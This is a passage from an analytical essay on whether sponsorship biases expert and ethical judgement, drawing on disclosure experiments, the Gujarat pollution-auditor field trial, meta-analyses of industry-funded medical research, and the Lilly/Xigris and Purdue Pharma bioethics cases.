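Nearly everyone undervalued the coin jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. That is why the undisclosed conflict in the table seems to have done no harm. Cain's dissertation therefore includes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out any disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with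 an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed it about $255,000. Estimators who received the disclosure discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate, but disclosing the conflict had also led advisers to give them worse advice.

Readers also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect.

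Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. A doctor or ethicist with industry ties usually believes the advice they give, and a reader cannot easily tell how much to discount it.

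A professional reputation may restrain advisers better than disclosure does. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Those clients rely on the advice, so an adviser who misleads them risks losing them. The finding is less reassuring for commissioned ethics research, because the client is the sponsor, while the people who rely on the research may be patients, soldiers or the public, who cannot switch to another adviser.

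An ethicist's situation also differs from the coin-jar experiments in a way that favours disclosure. Inflating a number is easy, and nobody in these experiments had to defend their advice, but an ethicist who overstates a conclusion has to give an argument for it, which critics can then attack.

### Doctors who read a funding label

Medical researchers have separately tested how disclosure affects readers, using a fixed text that its author cannot change in response to the disclosure. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 internal medicine specialists to read summaries of three trials of invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about its funding.

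The physicians could tell strong methods from weak ones. But if a drug company had paid for a trial, they rated its methods lower and were less willing to believe or act on its results, regardless of its actual quality. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research, according to a summary by NEJM, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). This may well have made them pay more attention to the funding labels than they would in ordinary practice.

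Two other randomised studies found that disclosure had much less effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* gave Dutch psychiatrists the summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they thought it was, despite their critical attitudes towards the drug industry, but a positive result made them more sceptical. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that either kind of disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

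So a funding disclosure sometimes makes doctors more sceptical and sometimes does not, and where it did, doctors trusted rigorous trials less as well as poor ones. Experiments on readers cannot establish how biased industry trials are, so they cannot show whether the physicians in Kesselheim's study discounted those trials too much. Disclosure also cannot alert readers to ties that authors leave out.

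### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Changing who hires and pays the expert is a more radical remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants and kept it for others. Under the new rules, the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements, a procedure called *back-checking*.

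Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically above it. The researchers called the system "largely corrupted". Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell sharply. The plants responded by cutting their emissions.

This is the best experimental evidence that the way an institution pays for scrutiny matters outside the laboratory. The auditors were professionals doing their normal work for real clients, and the reform changed the plants' conduct as well as the paperwork. The reform also resembles O'Connor and Freeborn's proposal for a public body that would distribute industry's research money, and recent proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund.

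The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the reform's parts. Under the new rules, an auditor could not lose a client by reporting bad news, did not depend on the plant for a fee, and stood some chance of getting caught if the figures were false. Any of these changes might have been enough on its own, or they might have worked only in combination. To find out, researchers would need to test each part with and without the others. Comparing the full package with the old system covers only two of the eight possible combinations.

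The answer matters a great deal for ethics. A university or public body could easily assign ethicists to companies at random and pay them from a common fund, but it could not back-check their judgements, because no instrument can measure whether a product is acceptable. If the Gujarat reform worked mainly because auditors feared back-checks, copying the rest of it might achieve little.

Murrie's experiment gives some reason for optimism about neutral appointment. The experts knew of no back-checks, and their scores differed only because of whom they thought they worked for, which neutral appointment would directly remove. The auditors and the experts also seem to have gone wrong in different ways. An auditor who repeatedly reports emissions just under the limit probably does so knowingly, and the threat of a second measurement should deter him. It would have much less effect on a psychologist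 who sincerely judges an offender to be more dangerous when the prosecution is paying.

### From scores and audits to moral argument

None of these experiments randomly assigned sponsors to ethicists or asked anyone to judge an ethics report. Their participants were psychologists, students, doctors and auditors, so any conclusion about commissioned ethics research is an extrapolation.

The fairness experiment supports the extrapolation best because what counts as a fair settlement is a moral question. An assigned role and a few dollars changed the students' answers, even when they were asked to take a neutral view. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2004) describes growing evidence that people's beliefs about fairness lean towards their own interests. Training in moral philosophy might protect ethicists, but the evidence from legal training is discouraging. Law schools teach students to argue either side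 of a case, and Spamann's students still leaned towards the side they had been assigned.

The size of the effect does not carry over to ethicists who advise companies. Court experts and mock litigants have an opponent and know they are on a side, whereas these ethicists usually think of their job as independent. That could make allegiance weaker, or just harder to notice. The laboratory tasks were also short and involved small sums. Years of salary might have a stronger effect, but an ethicist has more to lose than a student from a reputation for telling clients what they want to hear.

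Readers of an ethics paper can also judge its reasoning for themselves. Spamann's justices heard the same arguments as the advocates and ended up between them. This suggests that readers with no side can stay fairly balanced even when the authors are not, as long as they hear both cases, though a sponsor may pay for only one to be made.

Any ethicist could easily adopt the remedy that worked for the business students, which was to list the weaknesses of their own position. But philosophers already routinely raise objections to their own views, and they may choose ones they know how to answer. The students had a better reason to be candid, because they were about to guess what a judge had decided and would earn more if they got it right.

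The experiments also don't test whether the funder affects how the question is framed. The experimenters set the question and participants could not reject it, so a psychologist had to score the offender and a student had to name a settlement. The philosopher hired to study the supervision of an armed drone might reach the same answer if a charity had paid, but a charity might have asked whether the ministry should have the drone.

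## Statistical comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored studies in medicine

Thousands of published medical studies have sponsors on record, so researchers can look for a funding effect in real studies instead of laboratory experiments. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, analysts have published hundreds of comparisons of industry-funded and other clinical trials since the mid-1990s. Most concern whether a drug worked, a question of fact. Others concern whether a treatment is worth its price or whether doctors should use it, which are closer to the judgements an ethicist makes.

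### Trials of drugs and devices

The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from an international network that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers, who included Bero, gathered 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies came out in a drug's favour, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of sponsored studies did. (The National Academies workshop summary gives the difference as "about 30 times", which must be a slip for about 30 percent.)

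The reviewers found no sign that sponsored studies used weaker methods, which would have been an obvious explanation. Sponsored and unsponsored studies did equally well at randomising patients, concealing upcoming treatment assignments, following patients up and reporting all their outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which keeps patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment.

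Standard quality checks can miss a lot, though. A company can run a rigorous trial but compare its drug with a weak rival, or it can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. At the National Academies workshop, Bero described 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, which researchers had studied using internal company documents. Seven of the trials were never published. In others, a statistically significant outcome replaced the one the investigators had originally planned to report. Either problem would have been hard to notice from the published papers alone.

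Further bias enters when studies draw conclusions from their results. In the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (relative risk 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in those without industry money. Yet conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 sponsored experiments, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few experiments, that difference could still be due to chance.

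A funding effect does not appear consistently in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. But the effect still appears in prominent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of trials with both industry and other funding.

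The Cochrane reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2018), a journal article presenting the same findings, states only that sponsored studies "have" more favourable results. The second wording is better because such comparisons cannot establish a cause.

### Is a treatment worth its price?

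Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in *quality-adjusted life years*. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in health rated half as good counts as 0.5. To judge a new treatment, they divide its extra cost by its extra benefit. If a drug costs $30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a quality-adjusted life year, the ratio is 30,000 / 0.5, or $60,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

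Whether $60,000 is too much depends on the threshold it is compared with. Analysts often use $50,000, and sometimes $100,000 or $150,000. No experiment could determine the right threshold, because it represents how much a society is willing to pay for a year of healthy life. Any conclusion that a cost is acceptable therefore depends on a value judgment as well as a calculation. Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues (2013) explain in *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* that in several countries the cost-effectiveness ratio has become a key factor in whether the public pays for a treatment.

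Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses, 2,437 of them sponsored by industry. Of the sponsored analyses, 78.1 percent put the treatment below $50,000, against 65.4 percent of the others, a difference of 12.7 percentage points and a ratio of 1.19. The ratio is larger when the same data are expressed as unfavourable results, which made up 34.6 percent of unsponsored analyses and 21.9 percent of sponsored ones, a ratio of 1.58.

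Xie and Zhou also adjusted for differences in disease, region, publication date, type of treatment and study design, among other things. This mattered because 72 percent of the sponsored analyses concerned drugs, compared with 36 percent of the rest. After adjustment, the odds of a favourable verdict were 2.06 times as high for sponsored analyses as for the others (an *odds ratio* of 2.06, with an interval of 1.82 to 2.33). Odds are the share of favourable verdicts divided by the share of unfavourable ones, and before adjustment they were about 3.6 for sponsored analyses and 1.9 for the others. If 65.4 percent of unsponsored analyses are favourable, an odds ratio of 2.06 implies about 80 percent for sponsored ones, which makes them 1.2 times as likely to be favourable, not twice as likely.

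At the $150,000 threshold, 92.7 percent of sponsored analyses and 80.8 percent of the others were on the favourable side, about the same gap in percentage points as before. The adjusted odds ratio makes the funding effect look much larger. It rises to 3.34, mainly because so few sponsored analyses found a treatment to be clearly poor value.

Among analyses in which the new treatment was both better and more expensive, sponsored studies reported cost-effectiveness ratios about a third lower than unsponsored ones after adjustment. A reduction of that size would lower the drug's ratio from $60,000 to about $40,000, which is below the threshold.

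The funding effect was much larger in economic analyses that used a model, as most did, than in those based directly on a trial. Models require assumptions about such things as how long a benefit will last. The odds ratio was 2.16 for analyses that used a model and 1.12 for those based on a trial (interval 0.74 to 1.68), so there may have been no effect in the second group. This fits Murrie and colleagues' finding that the side that hired an expert mattered more on the scale that left more to the expert's discretion. The funding effect appeared among analyses with middling and high quality scores but not among those with the lowest.

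An analyst also has to decide whose costs to count. A narrow analysis covers only healthcare spending, while a wider one may include lost work or the time of unpaid carers. Industry-sponsored analyses took the wider view less often than others, 13 percent of the time against 19 percent. Xie and Zhou suggest that companies may simply be following the guidelines of the agencies that will assess their products. Kim, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018*, examined 45 national guidelines and found that two-thirds recommended the narrower view. The choice of costs does not account for the whole gap in cost-effectiveness ratios, either. In the registry that Xie and Zhou used, Kim and colleagues found a median ratio of $18,000 for sponsored analyses and $31,000 for others on the narrow view, and $27,000 and $36,000 on the wider one.

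Langley, Belsey and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, consider this kind of analysis worthless. They argue that quality-of-life scores can only rank states of health, so multiplying them by years makes no sense, and that a modeller can choose assumptions to reach almost any ratio. If they are right, a ratio below $50,000 does not show that a drug is good value. But sponsored analyses would still report ratios below that threshold more often, and health systems would still use them to make decisions.

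Langley and colleagues say that unsponsored modellers can also aim for a particular answer. Xie and Zhou's comparison group includes work funded by governments and healthcare organisations, some of which pay for drugs and want lower prices. A high ratio helps them bargain. We therefore cannot treat 65.4 percent as the correct figure and the other 12.7 points as the amount of bias.

### Guidelines, committees and editorials

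Doctors' recommendations come closer still to ethical judgement, because they require weighing benefits against harms and saying what others should do. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies that compared recommendations from authors or committee members who had financial conflicts of interest with recommendations from those who had none. The last column of the table shows how many more favourable recommendations to expect in 100 documents with a conflict than in 100 without.

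| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95 percent interval | Extra favourable per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 11 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 13 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 43 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 12 |
| All four types together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 14 |

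All four separate intervals include 1, so none of the four results excludes chance on its own. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, cite the figure for guidelines when they say that the extent to which conflicts influence recommendations "remains uncertain". That is fair, but the data on guidelines are compatible with a 69 percent increase in favourable recommendations as well as a 7 percent reduction.

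All four estimates are in the same direction, and the interval for the combined estimate excludes 1. Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine the document types only after planning the rest of the analysis, so the combined estimate calls for some caution. A bigger problem is that 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as in the drugs or patients they covered.

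Undisclosed ties probably make the estimates too low, because counting authors with such ties as independent makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Eleven of the studies relied entirely on authors' disclosures, and Lima and colleagues cite a review in which 32 percent of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

The ratio for opinion pieces is the most interesting for ethics, since an editorial, like an ethics paper, usually offers an argument and no new data. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that the association may be stronger there because authors have more room for interpretation. The evidence is too thin to conclude that money matters more as judgement plays a larger part. The ratios do rise from 1.27 for trial results to 1.34 for trial conclusions and 2.62 for opinion pieces, but the interval for opinion pieces is very wide, and the ratio for narrative reviews,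 which also leave plenty of room for interpretation, is only 1.20.

Votes on advisory committees give a much more precise estimate. Across 17,816 individual votes on whether to approve a drug or device, members with a financial conflict were 1.14 times as likely as others to vote in favour (interval 1.07 to 1.21). The effect is small, but it could decide a close vote. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration tightened its rules on the conflicts its committee members could have. The one study that looked only at later meetings found a weaker association, so the new rules may have helped.

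Interests other than money could also sway a recommendation. In a study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels that included a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening as panels without one, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) includes the possibility of no effect. Radiologists may recommend screening because they earn money from it, because their training has taught them its value, or both. Ethicists also have professional loyalties, even if they receive no industry money.

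### Reviews of second-hand smoke

The most extreme figure in this literature comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 on whether passive smoking damages health. Reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that it was harmless, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

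The figure of 88 is an odds ratio, which for such lopsided results is far larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 90 percent of the industry-linked reviews and 10 percent of the others had found passive smoking harmless, the odds would be 9 and 1/9 and the odds ratio would be 81, although the first percentage is only nine times the second. Even a ninefold difference would be much larger than any in the Cochrane review.

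Barnes and Bero also considered each review's topic, year of publication and whether it was peer reviewed. Bero told the National Academies workshop that only the sponsor was associated with the conclusion. Readers at the time could rarely have made the comparison themselves, because three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding.

Tobacco research is a poor guide to how large a funding effect to expect elsewhere. The industry was defending its main product against evidence that could ruin it, and few companies that hire ethicists are in that position. The case does show how much two sets of reviewers can disagree about the same published evidence.

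### Do sponsors simply have better products?

A company that spends its research budget on its most promising drugs should get more favourable results, even if its researchers are honest. This is the best innocent explanation of the Cochrane figures, and nobody has ruled it out entirely, but several comparisons suggest that it does not fully explain them.

In trials comparing one company's drug with another's, conclusions were 5.90 times as likely to favour the drug under test when its own maker was the sponsor as when the maker of the comparison drug was. The confidence interval is wide (2.79 to 12.49) but well above 1. The figure comes from an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, as summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. Industry paid for the trials on both sides of this comparison, so the difference cannot be explained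 by industry's products being better in general. However, each company may have paid only for trials that it expected to favour its own drug.

Catalá-López and colleagues collected 75 analyses of whether statins are worth their cost. Limiting the comparison to a single class of drugs removes much of the variation between products. Some analyses covered two groups of patients, so there were 89 conclusions in all. None of the 54 conclusions from sponsored analyses was neutral or unfavourable, compared with 13 of the other 35.

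Nearly all of that difference came from conclusions about patients who did not yet have heart disease, for whom the value of statins was controversial. For these patients, 11 of 19 unsponsored conclusions were neutral or unfavourable, compared with none of the 24 sponsored ones. For patients who already had heart disease, almost everyone approved of the drugs, and chance could explain the difference between sponsored and unsponsored conclusions. Sponsors had little to gain there, since independent analysts already agreed with them. The controversial case is more relevant to ethics research, because ethicists mostly work on questions that are still in dispute.

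Researchers have also compared meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing trials. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40 percent of those with industry support recommended the new drug without reservation, against 22 percent of the rest, a gap that chance could explain. But the same researchers had earlier found a statistically significant difference when they closely matched meta-analyses by drug and disease, which made product quality a much less likely explanation.

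Coders who knew how a study was funded could have been biased by it. If they expected industry-funded authors to be biased, they might have classified an ambiguous conclusion as favourable. Nejstgaard and colleagues consider it good method to hide conflicts of interest from coders, and they judged the coding of recommendations adequate in 17 of their 21 studies. In the registry that Xie and Zhou analysed, however, the same reviewers recorded both the sponsor and the cost ratio. That probably did little harm, because they were copying down a number. When Xie and Zhou included every ratio from each analysis instead of only the first, the odds ratio at $50,000 barely changed, from 2.06 to 1.96. Recording committee votes requires even less judgment from the coder than recording cost ratios.

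Committee votes also help address the objection about better products, because members of a committee hear the same evidence about the same drug. However, the pooled figure combines votes from many meetings, so it does not reflect only disagreements within a committee.

None of these studies separates selection from pressure, since a committee member's enthusiasm for a drug may have come before or after the consulting work. The comparisons would also miss a sponsor's influence on which questions researchers studied, because unbiased papers on those questions would show no funding effect. For example, five tobacco companies funded a Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as fumes from carpets. Bero told the National Academies workshop that none of those projects focused on second-hand smoke.

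### How to run the same comparison on ethics papers

All of this evidence concerns products and their effects on health or budgets. The Cochrane review covers studies of drugs and devices, and the four types of document that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed do not include ethics papers, so neither review can show whether industry-funded bioethicists approve of more than those without industry funding.

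A comparison of bioethics papers would be feasible but fairly large. If half of unsponsored papers approved of the practice they discussed, researchers would need about 225 papers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.26. They would also have to compare papers on the same technology, ideally on the same question about it. Otherwise, sponsored authors might seem lenient only because companies had asked them about less troubling products.

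Ethics papers would be harder to classify than medical studies, because many conclude that a practice is permissible under certain conditions, and a classifier has to decide whether those conditions amount to approval or rejection. At least two people should classify each paper without knowing who paid for it. They should also record whether the author considered rejecting the technology outright, since a count of conclusions alone would miss a narrow framing. Where journals do not require authors to disclose industry ties, researchers would have to search for those ties themselves.

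The effect of funding is easier to study in ethics than in drug trials in one respect, because ethicists often publish their views on a subject long before a company approaches them. Researchers could compare what the same people wrote before and after they received funding, and check whether unfunded colleagues changed their views as much over the same years. A shift towards approval that came only after the funding would suggest pressure, although access to a company's data may also give someone good reasons to change their mind.

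## Documented cases: bioethics paid for by drug companies

Statistical comparisons can show that sponsored work differs from other work, but rarely why. Individual cases can show when the money arrived, what the sponsor wanted and what the ethicists then wrote. But these cases usually become public because a journalist or a colleague thought something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often money distorts bioethics.

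### Xigris and the rationing campaign

In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Xigris, Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail. The approval relied on a single trial, and the agency's outside advisers had split evenly. Xigris cost $6,800 per treatment, the Associated Press reported in 2006, while standard care cost about $50 a day. Lilly had hoped for annual sales of at least $1 billion. After five years, they were $200 million, according to an NPR report on KPBS.

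Lilly hired a public relations firm, Belsito & Company, in 2002. Rampton, who wrote for PR Watch, described a campaign titled "The Ethics, the Urgency and the Potential", whose premise was that it was "unethical not to use the drug". Lilly also gave $1.8 million (NPR reported $2 million) to a group of doctors and bioethicists for a task force on Values, Ethics and Rationing in Critical Care (VERICC). Rationing here means withholding beneficial treatment because resources are limited. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, called the grant "a brilliant strategy", because bioethicists would help a company most willingly if they thought they were working for social justice.

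The fullest charge against Lilly came in *Surviving sepsis* (2006), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner, three scientists at the National Institutes of Health. They wrote that Belsito spread the word that hospitals were rationing Xigris and that this "systematically forced" doctors to decide who would live and who would die. They described VERICC, which was supposed to address the ethics of such rationing, as part of the same marketing effort, along with the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which set out to make doctors more aware of sepsis and to encourage treatment guidelines.

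The campaign's 2004 guidelines gave Xigris one of the highest ratings (Eichacker and Natanson, *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures*, 2008). Lilly had supplied more than 90 percent of the $861,000 in grants that funded the campaign and the guidelines, and about a fifth of the 46 guideline authors had previously taken money from the company. The campaign later included Xigris in a "bundle", a set of treatments hospitals can use to measure their own performance. The Infectious Diseases Society of America refused to endorse the guidelines.

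Lilly's spokeswoman, Judy Kay Moore, denied that the company had masterminded the task force or steered the guidelines. She told NPR that the task force and the campaign had both used Belsito by coincidence, and that Lilly had not recommended the firm to them. Lilly's formal reply, *In Response To A Letter To The Editor* (2006), defended the grants for the guidelines as proper and openly disclosed, but did not mention the task force.

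People who worked on the guidelines disagreed about how the guidelines began. Phil Dellinger, who helped lead the committee, told the Associated Press that academics had warned Lilly not to take a leading role, and that the company had agreed to give arm's-length grants to professional societies. Jean Carlet, a co-chair, said that Lilly had pushed for the guidelines to exist. Carlet did not think the company had influenced their recommendations, but added, "I might be wrong." Belsito reported on PRovoke Media, a public relations trade site, that two large hospital networks had adopted the guidelines, as its team had hoped.

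Eichacker, the company's lead critic, had voted against approving Xigris while advising the Food and Drug Administration, so he too had a view of the drug before the dispute. That hardly weakens the charge, which is mostly about who paid for what.

In October 2011 Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide, after a trial of 1,696 patients failed to show that it saved lives. Within 28 days, 26.4 percent of patients on Xigris had died, compared with 24.2 percent on a placebo (FDA, 2011). The relative risk was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.28, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial did not show that Xigris killed people, but it gave no reason to think the drug helped them.

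This undermines the idea that hospitals had been rationing Xigris, since withholding a treatment is rationing only if the treatment works. Lilly's publicists assumed that Xigris worked, although the government's advisers had been divided on that question. Anyone who then debated the ethics of rationing Xigris had already accepted that it worked, which was the point that mattered most to Lilly.

### What the task force published

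In *Rationing in the intensive care unit* (Truog, Brock and colleagues, 2006), the VERICC task force argued that rationing is unavoidable and ethically necessary, because hospitals cannot otherwise limit the cost of critical care and still distribute it justly. A hospital manager who accepted this argument could ethically justify refusing to buy Xigris. If Lilly wanted a particular verdict from VERICC, it was presumably almost the opposite, that hospitals should stop withholding expensive drugs.

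Hurst and Danis (2007), writing for the task force in *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment*, go further into what a doctor may do at the bedside. They distinguish three situations: two patients need the last free bed, a treatment would use up supplies that future patients will need, or a doctor judges that a treatment would help but too little to justify the cost. Their example of the third is a patient who already takes many drugs, for whom one more proven drug would add little.

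Hurst and Danis allow all three kinds of rationing under six conditions. Doctors should reason from general principles of justice, take account of differences between patients, apply the same process every time, make that process explicit and review it regularly. They should also ration only within a group whose members would make the same sacrifice for one another, such as the people covered by one insurance plan. Denying care to an uninsured patient to save the plan money would be unfair, because that patient could never benefit from the savings.

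Principles of justice sometimes conflict. Suppose one patient would gain slightly more from a treatment but another is much worse off. Hurst and Danis would treat the second patient, because passing over someone so badly off would be a greater wrong than losing a little benefit. If the first patient stood to gain far more and the second were only slightly worse off, they would treat the first.

Taken as a whole, Hurst and Danis's framework makes it easier to justify refusing an expensive drug, though two of its proposals could benefit Lilly. Giving priority to the worst off might favour a drug that regulators had approved only for patients at high risk of death. Hurst and Danis also suggest that hospital pharmacies could log refused requests for drugs outside their approved list, and the paperwork might discourage refusals. But both proposals have ordinary ethical reasons behind them, and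 a written record would also help a doctor defend a refusal.

The authors disclosed that an unrestricted grant from Lilly funded the task force and said that their funders had no part in the writing or the decision to publish. Their main support came from the National Institutes of Health and from Swiss universities and research funders. VERICC had paid for one author to travel to a congress.

Lilly's money probably affected which question these ethicists worked on, though the question was a real one. When the Society of Critical Care Medicine surveyed over 5,000 of its members in 2002, about two-thirds of those who replied said they would withhold a scarce treatment from one patient to give it to another who stood to gain more. Over half said they routinely withheld care they thought cost more than it was worth. But Lilly's $1.8 million made rationing a more prominent topic just when the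 price of Xigris was limiting its sales.

The task force left open the possibility that hospitals should spend the money on something else, which was the answer Lilly would have liked least. Its chair, Mitchell Levy of Brown University, planned software to help a hospital choose between new nurses, an X-ray machine and expensive new drugs. But at the launch, Levy narrowed the question by saying that people should ask how best to ration instead of whether rationing was happening. An ethics project had no reason to take up the separate question of whether any particular drug worked.

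Lilly could benefit from the project before the task force had reached any conclusions. Two trade articles, HospiMedica's *Task Force to Address Medical Rationing in ICUs* (2003) and Critical Care Plus' *Who Gets What in Critical Care?* (2003), covered the project without mentioning who was paying for it. One of the dilemmas at the start of the Critical Care Plus article concerned a costly new drug in short supply. When the task force's papers came out three and four years later, the publicity had already linked expensive drugs with agonising choices, regardless of what the papers concluded.

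The case suggests that the sponsor influenced the topic, but not that it influenced the conclusions. It resembles the "industrial distraction" that O'Connor and Freeborn describe, because respectable work on whether hospitals could afford every treatment drew attention away from whether Xigris was a good drug.

The sepsis guidelines are more troubling. Lilly paid for both projects and Levy helped lead both, but the guideline panel had to say whether doctors should use Xigris, and it recommended the drug for very ill patients. Hendry, a doctor who reviewed the affair in *Surviving Sepsis*, points out that the guidelines ranked treatments largely by whether randomised trials supported them. This helped Xigris, because new drugs need such trials to win approval, whereas antibiotics and fluids came into use without them and so ranked lower. An honest panel could have recommended Xigris using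 this method, especially as half of the government's advisers had also supported it.

### Purdue Pharma and the Center for Practical Bioethics

Ethicists at the Center for Practical Bioethics, a non-profit organisation in Kansas City, reached conclusions that suited their sponsor. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, gave the centre $1.5 million to endow a chair in pain and palliative care. Myra Christopher, the centre's founder and former president, held the chair. The main account of the centre's work on pain is the Center for Health Journalism's *Bioethics Center with Money Ties to Big Pharma Has Habit of Downplaying* (2012).

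In 2011 Christopher argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that the under-treatment of chronic pain was an ethical issue that bioethics had largely ignored. That year Christopher and colleagues also reported on the PAINS Initiative, a year-long project with 110 participants. They wrote that the media "overemphasize stories about outliers who abuse prescription pain medications", and that these stories led people to treat genuine patients as addicts. The project's three funders included Purdue and an advocacy group that Purdue had helped to set up. By then Purdue, its president and its chief lawyer had incurred penalties of $634.5 million for misleading the public about how addictive OxyContin was.

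Many patients in pain did lack good care, and the Center for Health Journalism credits the bioethics centre with thorough and important work on the subject. The problem is the framing, because fear of addiction looks like an obstacle to treatment if the question is why patients are not getting enough pain relief, but like a sensible precaution if the question is why so many people are dying of overdoses. Deaths from prescription painkillers in the United States reached nearly 19,000 in 2014, four times as many as in 2000.

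In 2012 the Senate Finance Committee began investigating links between painkiller manufacturers and groups that had promoted more generous prescribing. It asked the centre for detailed records of payments since 1997. The *American Journal of Bioethics*, which had kept its editorial office at the centre until a few months earlier, announced that its editors there had received no money from Purdue and that the centre had no say in their decisions.

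The centre came under scrutiny again over a federal advisory panel on pain. Late in 2015, several panel members attacked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's draft guideline that advised doctors to prescribe fewer opioids for chronic pain. Perrone (2016) reported in *Senator renews scrutiny of pharma ties on federal panel* that two panel members worked for the centre. One held the Purdue chair, and the other had received more than $8,660 in fees, meals and travel from makers of pain drugs. The agency issued the guideline in March 2016 despite the objections.

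Senator Ron Wyden questioned the National Institutes of Health, which had chosen the panel, about the members' ties to industry. The agency's director, Francis Collins, replied in April 2016 that all members had disclosed their income from drug companies and that the agency had taken care to balance their points of view. Wyden wrote again in June to complain that neither of the centre's employees had withdrawn from discussing the guideline. Nearly half of the members from outside government had apparent ties to drug companies or to groups that those companies funded. Perrone does not compare how members with and without such ties responded to the draft, which would have been the best available test of whether the ties mattered.

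The centre replied that drug and device companies had provided only about 5 percent of its funding over the previous four years. That figure is a good reason to doubt that the centre depended on industry to survive. But companies could still have paid for much of its work on pain, because a small share of an organisation's budget can be a large share of one programme. For example, 5 percent of a hypothetical $2 million annual budget would be $100,000, enough to pay for most of one ethicist's time. Purdue gave the Kansas City centre exactly $100,000 in 2013. The centre did not publish the amounts of individual donations, so outsiders could not work out how much of its work on pain the companies had paid for.

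The endowment probably created less pressure than the yearly gifts. A donor normally cannot take back an endowment, so the holder of the chair could have criticised opioids without losing the post, and the centre would have risked only Purdue's future donations.

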